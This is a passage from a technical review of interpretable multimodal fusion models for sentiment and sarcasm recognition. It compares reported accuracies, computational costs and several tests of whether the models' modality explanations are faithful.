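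Chance variation from the split cannot explain much either. Fifteen per cent of CMU-MOSI is about 330 clips, so an accuracy near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The other baselines suggest that MulT itself was the problem. Late fusion scored 75.2 per cent in Varshneya and colleagues' experiment and 70.5 per cent in Xin and colleagues', a difference of less than five points. Tensor methods did slightly better in the latter, with 76.6 per cent for low-rank fusion compared with 74.4 per cent for the Tensor Fusion Network. Harder data can therefore hardly explain MulT's 14-point drop. MulT beat late fusion by 7.5 points in Varshneya and colleagues' experiment and lost to it by 1.7 in Xin and colleagues'.

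Model size may be one reason. Xin and colleagues' settings for I2MoE on CMU-MOSI list a single fusion layer with one attention head. The plain MulT baseline was probably as small as one of I2MoE's five experts, because I2MoE has almost exactly five times as many parameters as the baseline. Tsai and colleagues used seven layers when they built Multimodal Routing on MulT. A weak baseline would also make I2MoE's 3.1-point gain look better than it is.

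There are also questions about Varshneya and colleagues' baselines. Their published commands train MulT for 5 passes through CMU-MOSEI and InTense for 200, although the appendix also states that all experiments ran for 100. If the commands are right, training MulT for longer might have widened the gap of 0.6 points. For MUStARD and UR-FUNNY, the command listed for MulT runs the training script for MNL, the additive model. This is probably a copying error, since the two models' published scores differ, but it makes the MulT results hard to reproduce.

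Even the gap between the same two opaque models varies from paper to paper. *Multi-Granularity Sentiment Integration for LLM-Based Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) lists 81.0 per cent for MulT on CMU-MOSI and 79.1 for the Tensor Fusion Network, a gap of 1.9 points. In Varshneya and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 8.3 points. If an interpretable model's score comes from one paper and an opaque model's score from another, the difference between them may therefore have nothing to do with interpretability.

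### MultiBench

*MultiBench* was an attempt to prevent such discrepancies. The 2021 benchmark covers 15 datasets and 20 prediction tasks in six areas: emotion and sentiment, healthcare, robotics, finance, human-computer interaction and multimedia. A standard program loads and preprocesses the data, splits it into training and test sets, and calculates the scores. Its toolkit, MultiZoo, contains 20 fusion and training methods, including tensor fusion and MulT. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a larger version with 28 datasets.

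MultiBench evaluates three things:

- **Performance** is accuracy, error or another measure suited to the dataset.
- **Complexity** covers the amount of input data, the number of parameters, the time and memory needed for training, and the time and memory needed for predictions.
- **Robustness** is how well a model copes with damaged inputs, such as misspelled words, background noise or a missing modality. One of its measures adjusts for accuracy on clean data, so that a model doesn't look robust merely because it started out more accurate.

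MultiBench applied existing methods to datasets from other research areas and improved on the best published results for 9 of the 15 datasets. Many of the earlier results had evidently never been compared with these methods.

A shared benchmark only helps if researchers use the same version of it. CMU-MOSEI has 22,777 clips in MultiBench, while Tsai and colleagues count 23,454. Xin and colleagues use three of the MultiBench datasets but divide them in their own way. Following MultiBench also means using the features it provides. For CMU-MOSI, Varshneya and colleagues therefore used GloVe, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. "Sick" has the same vector in praise as in a complaint, whereas newer language models compute a different vector for each context.

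### Opaque models in 2026

The strongest recent sentiment models build on large pretrained language models. *Semantic-Aligned Structural Abstraction for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports 89.0 per cent two-class accuracy on CMU-MOSI with such a model, about one point more than its closest competitor. In *Beyond Generative Decoding*, Wen and Tan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes in text, sound and video together. They replaced its text output with a small network that predicts a sentiment rating directly.

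The next table compares published scores of interpretable models with these results. The CMU-MOSEI accuracies of 87.5 and 54.4 per cent are from UniMSE, a text-to-text model for sentiment and emotion. They are the highest for this dataset in the "Multi-Granularity" paper's comparison.

| Dataset and measure | Interpretable model | Opaque model | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSI, two-class accuracy (%) | 80.8 (MNL) | 89.0 | 8.2 |
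| CMU-MOSI, two-class accuracy (%) | 79.7 (InTense) | 89.0 | 9.3 |
| CMU-MOSI, correlation | 0.661 (MRO) | 0.888 | 0.227 |
| CMU-MOSI, mean absolute error | 0.899 (PIDReg) | 0.551 | 0.348 |
| CMU-MOSEI, two-class accuracy (%) | 81.7 (Multimodal Routing) | 87.5 | 5.8 |
| CMU-MOSEI, seven-class accuracy (%) | 51.6 (Multimodal Routing) | 54.4 | 2.8 |
| CMU-MOSEI, correlation | 0.727 (MRO) | 0.790 | 0.063 |
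| CMU-MOSEI, mean absolute error | 0.620 (PIDReg) | 0.506 | 0.114 |

The correlations mean that MRO accounts for about 44 per cent of the variance in CMU-MOSI ratings, compared with 79 per cent for Wen and Tan's model. On CMU-MOSEI, the figures are 53 and 62 per cent. CMU-MOSI has only a tenth as many clips, so pretraining on other data probably helps more there. Wen and Tan's result on CMU-MOSI also varied little across four random starts, with an average correlation of 0.877 and a standard deviation of 0.009.

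Large language models do not score best on every measure. The "Multi-Granularity" paper's own model, which adds a fusion module to Qwen2.5-7B, was 87.8 per cent accurate on CMU-MOSI but 79.0 per cent on CMU-MOSEI, where MulT reached 84.6. Yet its average error on CMU-MOSEI was smaller, at 0.529 against MulT's 0.559. A model with smaller errors would normally classify more clips correctly too, so the paper may have taken the two CMU-MOSEI accuracies from experiments with different rules, for example on how to treat neutral clips.

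Asking a language model to write down its rating works much worse than predicting the number directly. Wen and Tan compared the two methods using the same model and training data. Even after fine-tuning, the written ratings had more than twice the error of the direct predictions. Their error was therefore above 1.1, which is worse than PIDReg's. Without fine-tuning, about 2.8 per cent of the answers contained no usable number. Changing the last step of an opaque model can thus reduce accuracy far more than any interpretable design in the first table does.

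The closest opaque comparison for MUStARD and UR-FUNNY is still Varshneya and colleagues' MulT from 2024, which scored 71.2 and 66.2 per cent respectively. These figures are a poor guide to what a model like Qwen2.5-Omni could achieve on sarcasm or humour.

### Interpretability or newer encoders

On CMU-MOSI, InTense scores 9.3 points below the best 2026 model. It trails MulT by 3.0 points in the paper by Varshneya and colleagues, and the 2026 model scores 6.3 points above that MulT result. Progress among opaque models therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap. The remaining third is not due to interpretability alone, because MulT has its own transformer layers, while InTense and the other models the paper implemented use the same recurrent encoders.

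Changing only the encoders can shift InTense's accuracy by as much as the gap between it and MulT. Replacing the simplest encoders, which have no recurrent layers, with recurrent ones raised InTense's accuracy by 1.5 points on CMU-MOSI, 1.8 on CMU-MOSEI, 1.2 on UR-FUNNY and 3.2 on MUStARD. With transformer encoders, InTense came within 0.4 points of MulT on UR-FUNNY but stayed 3.2 points behind on CMU-MOSI. *MIAR* (2026) compared text encoders on text alone. Features from the language model ChatGLM beat those from BERT on CMU-MOSI. Features from CLAP, a model trained on sound and text, also beat BERT's on CMU-MOSI but did worse than BERT's on two-class sentiment in CMU-MOSEI.

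The fairest comparisons keep the encoders fixed and change only the fusion. Wörtwein and colleagues did this with features from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019. On CMU-MOSI, MRO's correlation was 0.001 below that of the single trimodal network, whereas it differed from that of Wen and Tan's model by 0.227. When all three methods used the same encoders, InTense beat joined vectors and the Tensor Fusion Network on all four video datasets. On MUStARD, Yu and colleagues' experts, built on the language model Qwen2, beat a single copy of the model at 1.5 billion parameters, but the single copy did better at 7 billion.

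These comparisons suggest that interpretable fusion loses little accuracy when the opaque alternative is also simple, but they are weaker evidence about current systems. Restricting interactions may also have little effect on accuracy simply because such tasks seldom need them. When Wörtwein and colleagues removed MRO's interaction terms, its mean score over ten tasks, including those on CMU-MOSI and CMU-MOSEI, fell by only 0.012.

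Filippakopoulos, Kallioras and colleagues (2026), in *Segregate, Refine, Integrate*, come closest to a test on a modern language model. Their model, SeRIn, keeps the language model frozen and adds three groups of learned vectors to the transcript, one for sound, one for video and one for both. An attention mask controls which group can read which:

1. The transcript's vectors read only earlier words, so the added groups never change them.
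2. The sound group reads the words and its own vectors, and receives information from the sound encoder. The video group works in the same way with the video encoder.
3. The audiovisual group reads everything, but the other groups cannot read it.
4. A final network combines all the groups and the words without restrictions.

Filippakopoulos and colleagues compared SeRIn with DeepMLF, an earlier model that puts all the added vectors in one shared group. Both models had the same number of added vectors and the same depth of fusion. SeRIn did better on every measure on CMU-MOSEI and on CH-SIMS, a Chinese dataset. When the researchers removed the separation between modalities but kept SeRIn's extra parameters, the model did worse than DeepMLF. Keeping modalities apart during most of the processing can therefore improve accuracy.

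SeRIn still doesn't show what each modality contributed. The sound group receives the whole transcript at every layer, so it contains information about the words, and the final network can create any interaction. Separating the modalities' contributions would require a sound group without access to the words and a different last step, such as a sum of terms.

Models like Qwen2.5-Omni pose a harder problem because they combine the modalities inside the encoder. Wen and Tan predict sentiment from the vector at the last position in the sequence, which already depends on words, sound and video. An interpretable layer placed on top could not separate them again. To use MRO, developers would have to run the encoder seven times per clip: once for each modality, once for each pair and once for all three. They would also have to freeze the encoder or give each run separate trainable parameters. Otherwise,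 training on pairs would change the single-modality outputs, which MRO's stop-gradient is supposed to prevent.

### Components, training passes and inference time

MRO and Multimodal Routing have one component for each modality and each combination of modalities, or 2^M − 1 components for *M* modalities. I2MoE needs only *M* + 2 experts, but during training it runs each expert once on the complete input and once more for every modality it replaces with noise. MulT has a crossmodal transformer for each ordered pair of modalities.

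| Modalities | MulT: ordered pairs | MRO or Routing: components | I2MoE: experts | I2MoE: expert runs per training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 63 | 8 | 56 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,023 | 12 | 132 |

I2MoE grows more slowly but gives less detail, since a single synergy expert covers all combinations. With InTense, the designer chooses which products to include. This matters because the products grow quickly with the number of modalities. With vectors of eight numbers, a product of six modalities has 262,144 entries.

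Xin and colleagues measured how much longer I2MoE takes than MulT on the same graphics processor:

| Dataset | Modalities | Training time compared with MulT | Inference time compared with MulT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 4 | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| MIMIC | 3 | 15.0 times | 6.1 times |
| CMU-MOSI | 3 | 6.4 times | 5.3 times |
| IMDB | 2 | 12.2 times | 6.1 times |
| ENRICO | 2 | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |

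They call the extra computation moderate and roughly proportional to the number of experts. That is fair for inference on some datasets, but training on MIMIC took 15 times as long with only five experts. The 20 expert runs per training example explain this increase better than the number of experts does. ADNI has the most experts but the smallest increase, probably because its brain scan encoder takes most of the time and runs only once per example.

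The published parameter counts leave out the encoders. MulT's count on CMU-MOSI is 134,402, but a single recurrent encoder of the stated size has more than 196,000 parameters. I2MoE therefore has four to six times as many parameters only in the fusion part, and the ratio between the complete models is smaller.

Training MRO's seven networks took 1.6 times as long as training the single trimodal network on CMU-MOSI and 1.8 times as long for sentiment on CMU-MOSEI, which is less than their number suggests. For happiness on CMU-MOSEI, however, it took more than four times as long. These times also depend on the settings that worked best for each model. The parameter counts in the same table don't help with the comparison. It lists 138,263 for both the single network and the seven jointly trained networks on CMU-MOSI, so the second count cannot include all seven.

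Extra runs take a lot of computation when the encoder is large. Wen and Tan trained only about 1.14 per cent of their model's parameters and compressed the rest to four bits each, which let them run it on one consumer graphics card with 10 to 21 gigabytes of memory. Even so, the trained part has about 103 million parameters. If developers froze the encoder completely, they could compute its outputs for all seven combinations once and reuse them throughout training. Every new clip would still need seven runs instead of one. Exact Shapley values for three modalities would take about as much computation, since they require the model's output for all eight subsets, including the empty one.

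Wörtwein and colleagues suggest limiting the growth in MRO's size by letting the networks for pairs reuse intermediate results from the single-modality networks. This would work with separate encoders for words, voice and face, but a model that mixes the modalities from its first shared layer has few single-modality results to reuse.

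## Whether the explanations are faithful

Interpretable fusion is worth its extra computation only if its explanations are faithful. Researchers have looked for evidence of faithfulness in five ways: using artificial data with a known answer, measuring leakage, removing or replacing a component, retraining from different random starts, and comparing the explanations with human judgement. None of the main models has passed all five tests.

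| Model | Known answer | Leakage | Removal or replacement | Random starts | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal Routing | Failed | High | Mixed, in a clinical successor | Not reported | Six chosen clips |
| MRO | Passed | Near zero | Exact by design | Not reported for single clips | Weak correlation |
| InTense | Passed with independent modalities | Not measured | Exact by design for single clips | Reported for accuracy only | None |
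| I2MoE | Mixed, in a later version | Not measured | Small effect, in a later version | Reported for accuracy only | 70 per cent of ratings positive |
| PIDReg | Mixed | Not measured | Correct ranking on one task, after retraining | Not reported | None |

Artificial data can prove an explanation wrong if the task has only one solution. An exclusive-or meets this condition because no model can predict it without using the interaction between its inputs. If a task has several solutions, the rule used to generate the labels doesn't show which one the model learned.

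Leakage measurements show whether a component labelled as an interaction really is one, but not whether the model should be using it. For example, a model with no leakage could still recognise sarcasm by the voice of one actor.

Removal tests are not very informative for MRO and InTense. Their outputs are sums, so deleting a term changes the output by exactly that term's value, even if the term is mislabeled. Removal tests are more informative for Multimodal Routing, because its plotted weights leave out part of each contribution.

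Retraining a model from different random starts shows whether an explanation depends on chance. In Hessel and Lee's experiments, two training runs of the same model chose the same label in an average of about 96 per cent of cases, so even the predictions are not fully stable. An explanation that changes between runs may still be faithful, because the models may have learned different solutions. Stability does not prove faithfulness either, since a method that always gave text the highest score would be perfectly stable.

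The best-replicated result is that Multimodal Routing's explanations can be unfaithful. Wörtwein and colleagues found heavy leakage in the model, and Varshneya and colleagues separately found that it overrated the combination of all three modalities. Wan and colleagues reran I2MoE only as a baseline and did not test its explanations. They obtained 64.1 per cent accuracy on the Alzheimer's dataset ADNI, close to the 65.1 per cent that Xin and colleagues had reported with a different set-up.

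### Two bits that always agree

The hardest problem arises when modalities are correlated. Suppose the text and the video each contain one bit, *t* and *v*. The bits are always equal, and each value occurs in half the clips. The label is their product. Three models then predict it perfectly:

| t | v | Occurs in the data | Product | First bit alone | Second bit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
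| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first model uses an interaction between the text and the video, the second ignores the video, and the third ignores the text. Their outputs differ only on the mismatched inputs in the last two rows. No amount of real data could distinguish the models, because such inputs never occur in it.

EMAP creates the mismatched inputs artificially. As with the independent bits earlier, the additive version of the product model outputs 0.75 for the pair (1, 1) and −0.25 for (0, 0), so a cut-off of 0.5 still labels both pairs correctly. The other two models are already additive, so EMAP leaves them unchanged, and none of the three loses accuracy.

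The terms behind EMAP's formula do differ between the models. For the product model, text and video each contribute plus or minus 0.25, and the interaction is 0.25 on both real pairs. For the first-bit model, text contributes plus or minus 0.5 and the other terms are zero. These values are correct for each function, but they depend on its outputs for mismatched pairs, which training never covered. A neural network trained on the real pairs could output almost anything for those.

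MRO would report no interaction. Its single-modality networks can predict the label perfectly from *t*, from *v*, or from any mixture such as 0.3*t* + 0.7*v*, which leaves no error for the pair network to correct. Since the loss is zero for every mixture, the random starting weights and the details of training determine how much credit each modality gets.

The pair network learns to output zero on the real pairs, but the loss does not determine its output on mismatched pairs. Suppose it outputs 0.4 on both mismatched pairs. Each of its averages in the leakage formula is then 0.2, which gives a unimodal contribution of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2 on every real clip. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the measured leakage is 0.4, even though the pair network has no effect on any real prediction. Wörtwein and colleagues measured near-zero leakage, which suggests that their networks rarely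 behaved this way.

InTense would also report no interaction. If each encoder outputs a single number, for example, normalisation turns each bit into −1 or 1. The product of the text and video values is then always 1, and subtracting its average leaves zero. Because the two values are identical, only their total weight affects the prediction. At *p* = 1, the setting in the published experiments, the penalty on the last layer depends on the sum of the two norms. Weights of 1 and 0 therefore incur the same penalty as 0.5 and 0.5, so text could receive a relevance of 1, 0.5 or 0. Any larger *p* would give the equal split the smallest penalty. This would make the relevance scores stable, but only because the designer had chosen a different penalty.

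The answer changes again if the bits are still always equal but are 1 in only a third of the clips. The corrected product is then an exact copy of either bit, as in the earlier example of a feature shared by words and voice. InTense now has three identical blocks, and at *p* = 1 it could assign all the relevance to the "interaction".

Information decomposition classifies information that appears in both text and video as redundant, rather than assigning it to one of them. This correctly describes the data, but it doesn't show which source a particular model uses.

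### Functional ANOVA with dependent inputs

The functional ANOVA gives a unique answer when the inputs are independent; otherwise, the result depends on how one computes the averages. For a given text, EMAP averages over all videos rather than only those that occur with that text. Hessel and Lee note that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Giles Hooker both recommended averaging over all values.

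For the two equal bits, the alternative uses no mismatched inputs, but it cannot distinguish the three models. Text with *t* = 1 occurs only with video with *v* = 1, so the average output for each is 1 in all three models. EMAP's formula would then give 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 for a pair whose real output is 1, because it counts the shared evidence twice. Averaging over all videos avoids this double counting but relies on artificial inputs.

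Lengerich and colleagues' rule, which requires the interaction to average to zero along each input, takes the real distribution into account by weighting each combination by how often it occurs. Let the two bits disagree in a share ε of the clips, split evenly between the two mismatched pairs. For the product model, the interaction is then ε/2 on matched pairs and −(1 − ε)/2 on mismatched ones:

| Clips in which the bits disagree | Interaction on matched pairs | Interaction on mismatched pairs |
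|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| 1% | 0.005 | −0.495 |

Every row uses the same function. As the bits agree more often, its interaction almost disappears from typical clips and concentrates in the rare mismatches. When the bits always agree, the interaction is zero on all real clips, and the division between text and video is no longer unique.

Real modalities fall between these extremes. Cheerful words often come with a smile, but in some sarcastic clips they don't. If 1 per cent of the clips in a dataset of 1,000 were mismatched, only ten would show how a model handles a mismatch. Collecting more real mismatches, for example by recording actors speaking the same line with different expressions, would therefore help more than refining the formula.

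### Recent tests of modality attributions

*Which Modality Decides?* tested explanation methods on classifiers whose reliance on each modality was known. Each input paired an image of a coloured digit with a text record containing a number independent of the digit. One classifier learned to report the number in the image, and another learned to report the number in the text. Both used the language model Gemma 3 with a small network on top. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct modality first on 100 inputs per classifier, averaged over three runs of the method.

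| Method | Classifier that needs the image (%) | Classifier that needs the text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 94.3 | 12.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 99.7 | 40.0 |
| MM-SHAP | 28.0 | 97.0 |
| MultiViz | 57.3 | 100.0 |
| InterSHAP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Input × gradient multiplies each input value by how sensitive the output is to that value. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from randomly masked inputs. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, the paper's own method, generates realistic alternative inputs instead of masking.

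Testing only the text classifier would have hidden a flaw in MM-SHAP. The method looks almost perfect there, but on the image classifier, where the credit belonged to the image, it still gave text the larger average share, 55 per cent. It sums absolute values, so many small effects of irrelevant words may have added up. InterSHAP and the new method assigned 6 to 7 per cent to interactions, although neither task needed any.

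This is good evidence that the two most successful methods can find a dominant modality, but it doesn't cover the problem of the equal bits, because the numbers in the image and the text were independent.

A second experiment in the paper provides weaker evidence. The researchers gradually blanked out one modality, and its share fell to zero. They acknowledge that this shows sensitivity to corruption rather than faithfulness. Replacing a completely blank modality changes nothing, so its share must be zero.

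*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) does the reverse of masking. It starts with a missing modality, such as a brain scan, and restores the real measurement. An explanation that identifies the scan as worth acquiring counts as correct if restoring it changes the model's prediction. Using real measurements avoids the strange inputs that masking produces. But the test requires patients with complete records, who in this study differed from the others in age and stage of disease. The test also cannot show whether the change made the prediction more accurate.

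The same study measures how much importance explanations assign to values that a program filled in. This importance may be a mistake, or it may arise because the fact that a test is missing is itself informative. The study could not separate these two possibilities.

### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers who study text models have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined models that turn each word into a vector and use attention weights to average the vectors. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also rank as important by other measures, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

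They compared the weights with two such measures, the gradient and the change in the prediction when they left a word out. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the first three datasets, it shows the first of the two classes.

| Dataset | Recurrent encoder: gradient | Recurrent encoder: leaving words out | Simple encoder: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
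| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| AG News articles | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace also changed the weights without changing the rest of the network. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". Different weights highlighted "was" instead, but the predicted score stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In a related experiment by Serrano and Smith, setting the highest weight to zero often left the prediction unchanged, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022).

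Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. They also objected that a test must consider the whole model, because training adjusts the weights together with everything else. They proposed four tests:

- replacing the learned weights with equal ones, to see whether the task needs attention at all
- retraining from several random starts, to see how much the weights normally vary
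- giving the learned weights to a simpler model, to see whether they contain useful information
- training a complete second model to make similar predictions with very different weights

According to the 2022 survey, attention was not essential on some datasets, because equal weights worked about as well. But the simpler model, which read each word separately, did much better with the learned weights than without them. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that the weights from the deliberately different models did poorly in this simpler model. The learned weights had therefore captured real information about the words.

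*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate did not settle whether attention is interpretable. The two sides' findings are compatible, because attention weights can contain useful information about which words matter for a task even if other weights would produce the same prediction.

### What the dispute implies for routing and expert weights

Jain and Wallace's results were much better with the simple encoder, which processes each word separately. In the recurrent encoder, each word's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so a weight on "waste" is partly a weight on the rest of the sentence. Multimodal Routing's combined features and I2MoE's experts similarly mix modalities, but the single-modality components of MRO and InTense do not.

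Most of the 2019 tests would be easy to repeat on fusion models. Researchers could shuffle the routing coefficients or expert weights for a clip and measure how much the prediction changes. They could also retrain the model several times and check whether the same combination gets the highest weight each time. If the voice were linked to strongly negative sentiment in only one run out of ten, the link would be weak evidence of how people express negative feelings.

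Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, intervened in this way on three language models built from experts. They ranked the active experts by four measures, including how often the model uses each expert and the average weight it receives. At 200 positions in a text, they switched off the highest-ranked expert, then the lowest-ranked one, and compared the damage to next-word prediction.

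None of the four measures reliably predicted which expert mattered more in any of the five layers tested per model. The weight at the specific position did better, but only in the last layer of one model, OLMoE, and the effect was small (0.23 standard deviations). In OLMoE's earlier layers, removing seven of the eight active experts hardly changed the average loss, so the experts had little effect for any ranking to predict.

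This is a reason to be cautious about I2MoE's global explanation, which also averages expert weights over a dataset. But the comparison is limited because the language models have many layers, and later layers can compensate for a missing expert, whereas I2MoE adds up its experts' outputs only once, at the end.

*SHAP-Weighted Cross-Modal Expert Fusion for Emotion and Sentiment Recognition* (2026) used explanations to set the weights of a model's experts. For each clip, the model gave more weight to experts whose features had larger Shapley values. The paper found that these values were not necessarily a reliable signal for weighting, and that the weights depended strongly on how the model combined each expert's feature scores into one number.

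### Randomised parameters and shuffled labels

Another check is to damage the model on purpose and see whether the explanation changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. One replaces the trained parameters with random numbers, and the other retrains the model on shuffled labels. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the model learned. A faithful explanation must pass this check, but an explanation can change with the parameters and still be uninformative.

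Multimodal researchers rarely run these checks. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a systematic review of explanations for attention-based multimodal models, found no study that had used them. *RiVaT-Fuse* (2026), which presents a tensor-fusion model, reports how the model's output changes when inputs are deleted or inserted, but states that its evaluation includes no randomisation checks.

For several interpretable fusion models, the formulas alone reveal part of the result:

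| Explanation | Parameters one could randomise without changing it |
|---|---|
| Multimodal Routing: plotted *pr* values | The output vectors *o* |
| InTense: global relevance scores | All encoders |
| I2MoE: expert weights | All experts |
| PIDReg: amounts of information | The network that makes the final prediction |
| MRO: the separate terms | None that affect the prediction |

Randomising the output vectors of Multimodal Routing would change its predictions completely but leave every plotted value the same, because the explanations leave out those vectors. MRO's terms, and the signed terms that InTense computes for single clips, would change along with the output.

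Training InTense on shuffled labels would be a useful test. The model would have nothing real to learn, but its relevance scores would still add up to one unless every weight fell to zero. Those scores would show how large a difference between two scores can arise by chance.

The results of such checks also need careful interpretation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a finding by Binder and colleagues that explanations can look deceptively similar before and after the network is randomised. Some of their structure comes from the input, so it remains even in a random network.

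### Retraining after removal

Remove-and-retrain tests avoid giving a model masked inputs that it never saw in training. Researchers delete an explanation's highest-ranked features throughout the dataset, train a new model and check how much accuracy falls. Wan and colleagues cite a benchmark of this type in which many common explanation methods did no better than random rankings.

Retraining creates a different problem when modalities share information. If a model uses only the first of the two equal bits, setting that bit to zero lowers its accuracy from 100 to 50 per cent, which correctly shows that the model depends on it. But if researchers remove the bit and retrain, the new model uses the second bit and again scores 100 per cent, so the first bit looks unimportant even though the original model used nothing else.

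Remove-and-retrain therefore tests whether the data contain a substitute for the removed information, whereas masking measures what a particular model uses. Comparisons with single-modality models, such as those by Varshneya and colleagues and by Ma and Yu, have the same limitation as retraining, since they can support the claim that text is informative but not that the fusion model relied on it.

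### How far people agree about interactions

Human judgement might seem a natural way to settle which modalities matter. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, tested how consistent that judgement is. They took 50 examples from each of five datasets: CMU-MOSEI, UR-FUNNY, MUStARD and two sets of questions about images, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR. Twelve people with knowledge of machine learning worked in groups of three, and each group had a different task:

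- One group rated redundancy, the unique information in each modality, and synergy directly, on a scale from 0 to 5.
- One group predicted the label from the first modality, from the second and from both. Different people saw each version.
- Two groups predicted the label from one modality, then saw the other and could change their answer. They differed in which modality came first.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on the direct ratings was 0.43 for redundancy, 0.47 and 0.54 for unique information, and 0.49 for synergy. Liang and colleagues had earlier reported 0.68 to 0.72 in their paper on information decomposition. In the newer study, raters' average confidence was above 4 out of 5, and the researchers call the ratings reasonably reliable.

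On the video datasets, however, agreement about the two most important quantities was slightly worse than chance:

| Dataset | Unique to language | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| CMU-MOSEI | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| UR-FUNNY | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| MUStARD | −0.08 | −0.04 |

The overall agreement figure for synergy, 0.49, must come from pooling all five datasets, because averaging the separate figures could not produce it. Annotators gave synergy almost 5 points for questions about images and between 1.5 and 2.4 for videos. This difference raises the pooled agreement because everyone could see that a question about an image needs the image. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show how well annotators agree on harder cases, such as whether a particular joke depends on the speaker's face.

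Liang and colleagues attribute the disagreement on videos to a real ambiguity. Some people find the sarcasm in the words alone, while others think the words become sarcastic only in combination with the face. Agreement about synergy was higher when humour or sarcasm was present (0.13) than when it was absent (−0.10).

For subjective tasks, Liang and colleagues recommend asking people to predict the label before and after they see the second modality, then calculating the interactions from their answers. People agreed more on these predictions, with agreement scores of 0.69 to 0.70 once they had seen both modalities. The calculated amounts still depend on the procedure. For MUStARD, synergy was 0.16 with this method and 0.32 when different people judged each version.

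Wörtwein and colleagues' perception study had a sounder basis, because it asked people to rate emotions rather than interactions. The average ratings had a reliability above 0.9 for every version, so unreliable ratings can't explain why MRO's interactions correlated so weakly with the human ones. One reason may be that the model is less accurate than people at detecting emotion from individual modalities. It explained 66 to 68 per cent of the variance in emotion ratings, compared with 85 per cent for the weighted sum of people's ratings.

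Even if people agreed perfectly on how they understand a clip, their agreement would not show how a model interprets it. If a model recognised sarcasm only by an actor's voice, for example, annotators might reject an explanation that correctly credits the voice. Training a model to produce explanations that people like can therefore make errors harder to notice.

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that aims to keep written explanations faithful to the model. The researchers pass a classifier's internal vector to the language model GPT-2, which writes an explanation of the prediction. GPT-2 learns from explanations written by people, which are plausible but do not describe the classifier. To correct for this, a second classifier must reproduce the original prediction from GPT-2's output. The two classifiers must also respond similarly when the researchers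 copy internal values from one example to another.

This is a stronger requirement than plausibility, but the second classifier reads the scores GPT-2 gives every word in its vocabulary, summed over the sentence, rather than the words the user sees. Small differences in these scores could reveal the prediction without changing any word of the explanation. A stricter test would give the second classifier only the printed text.
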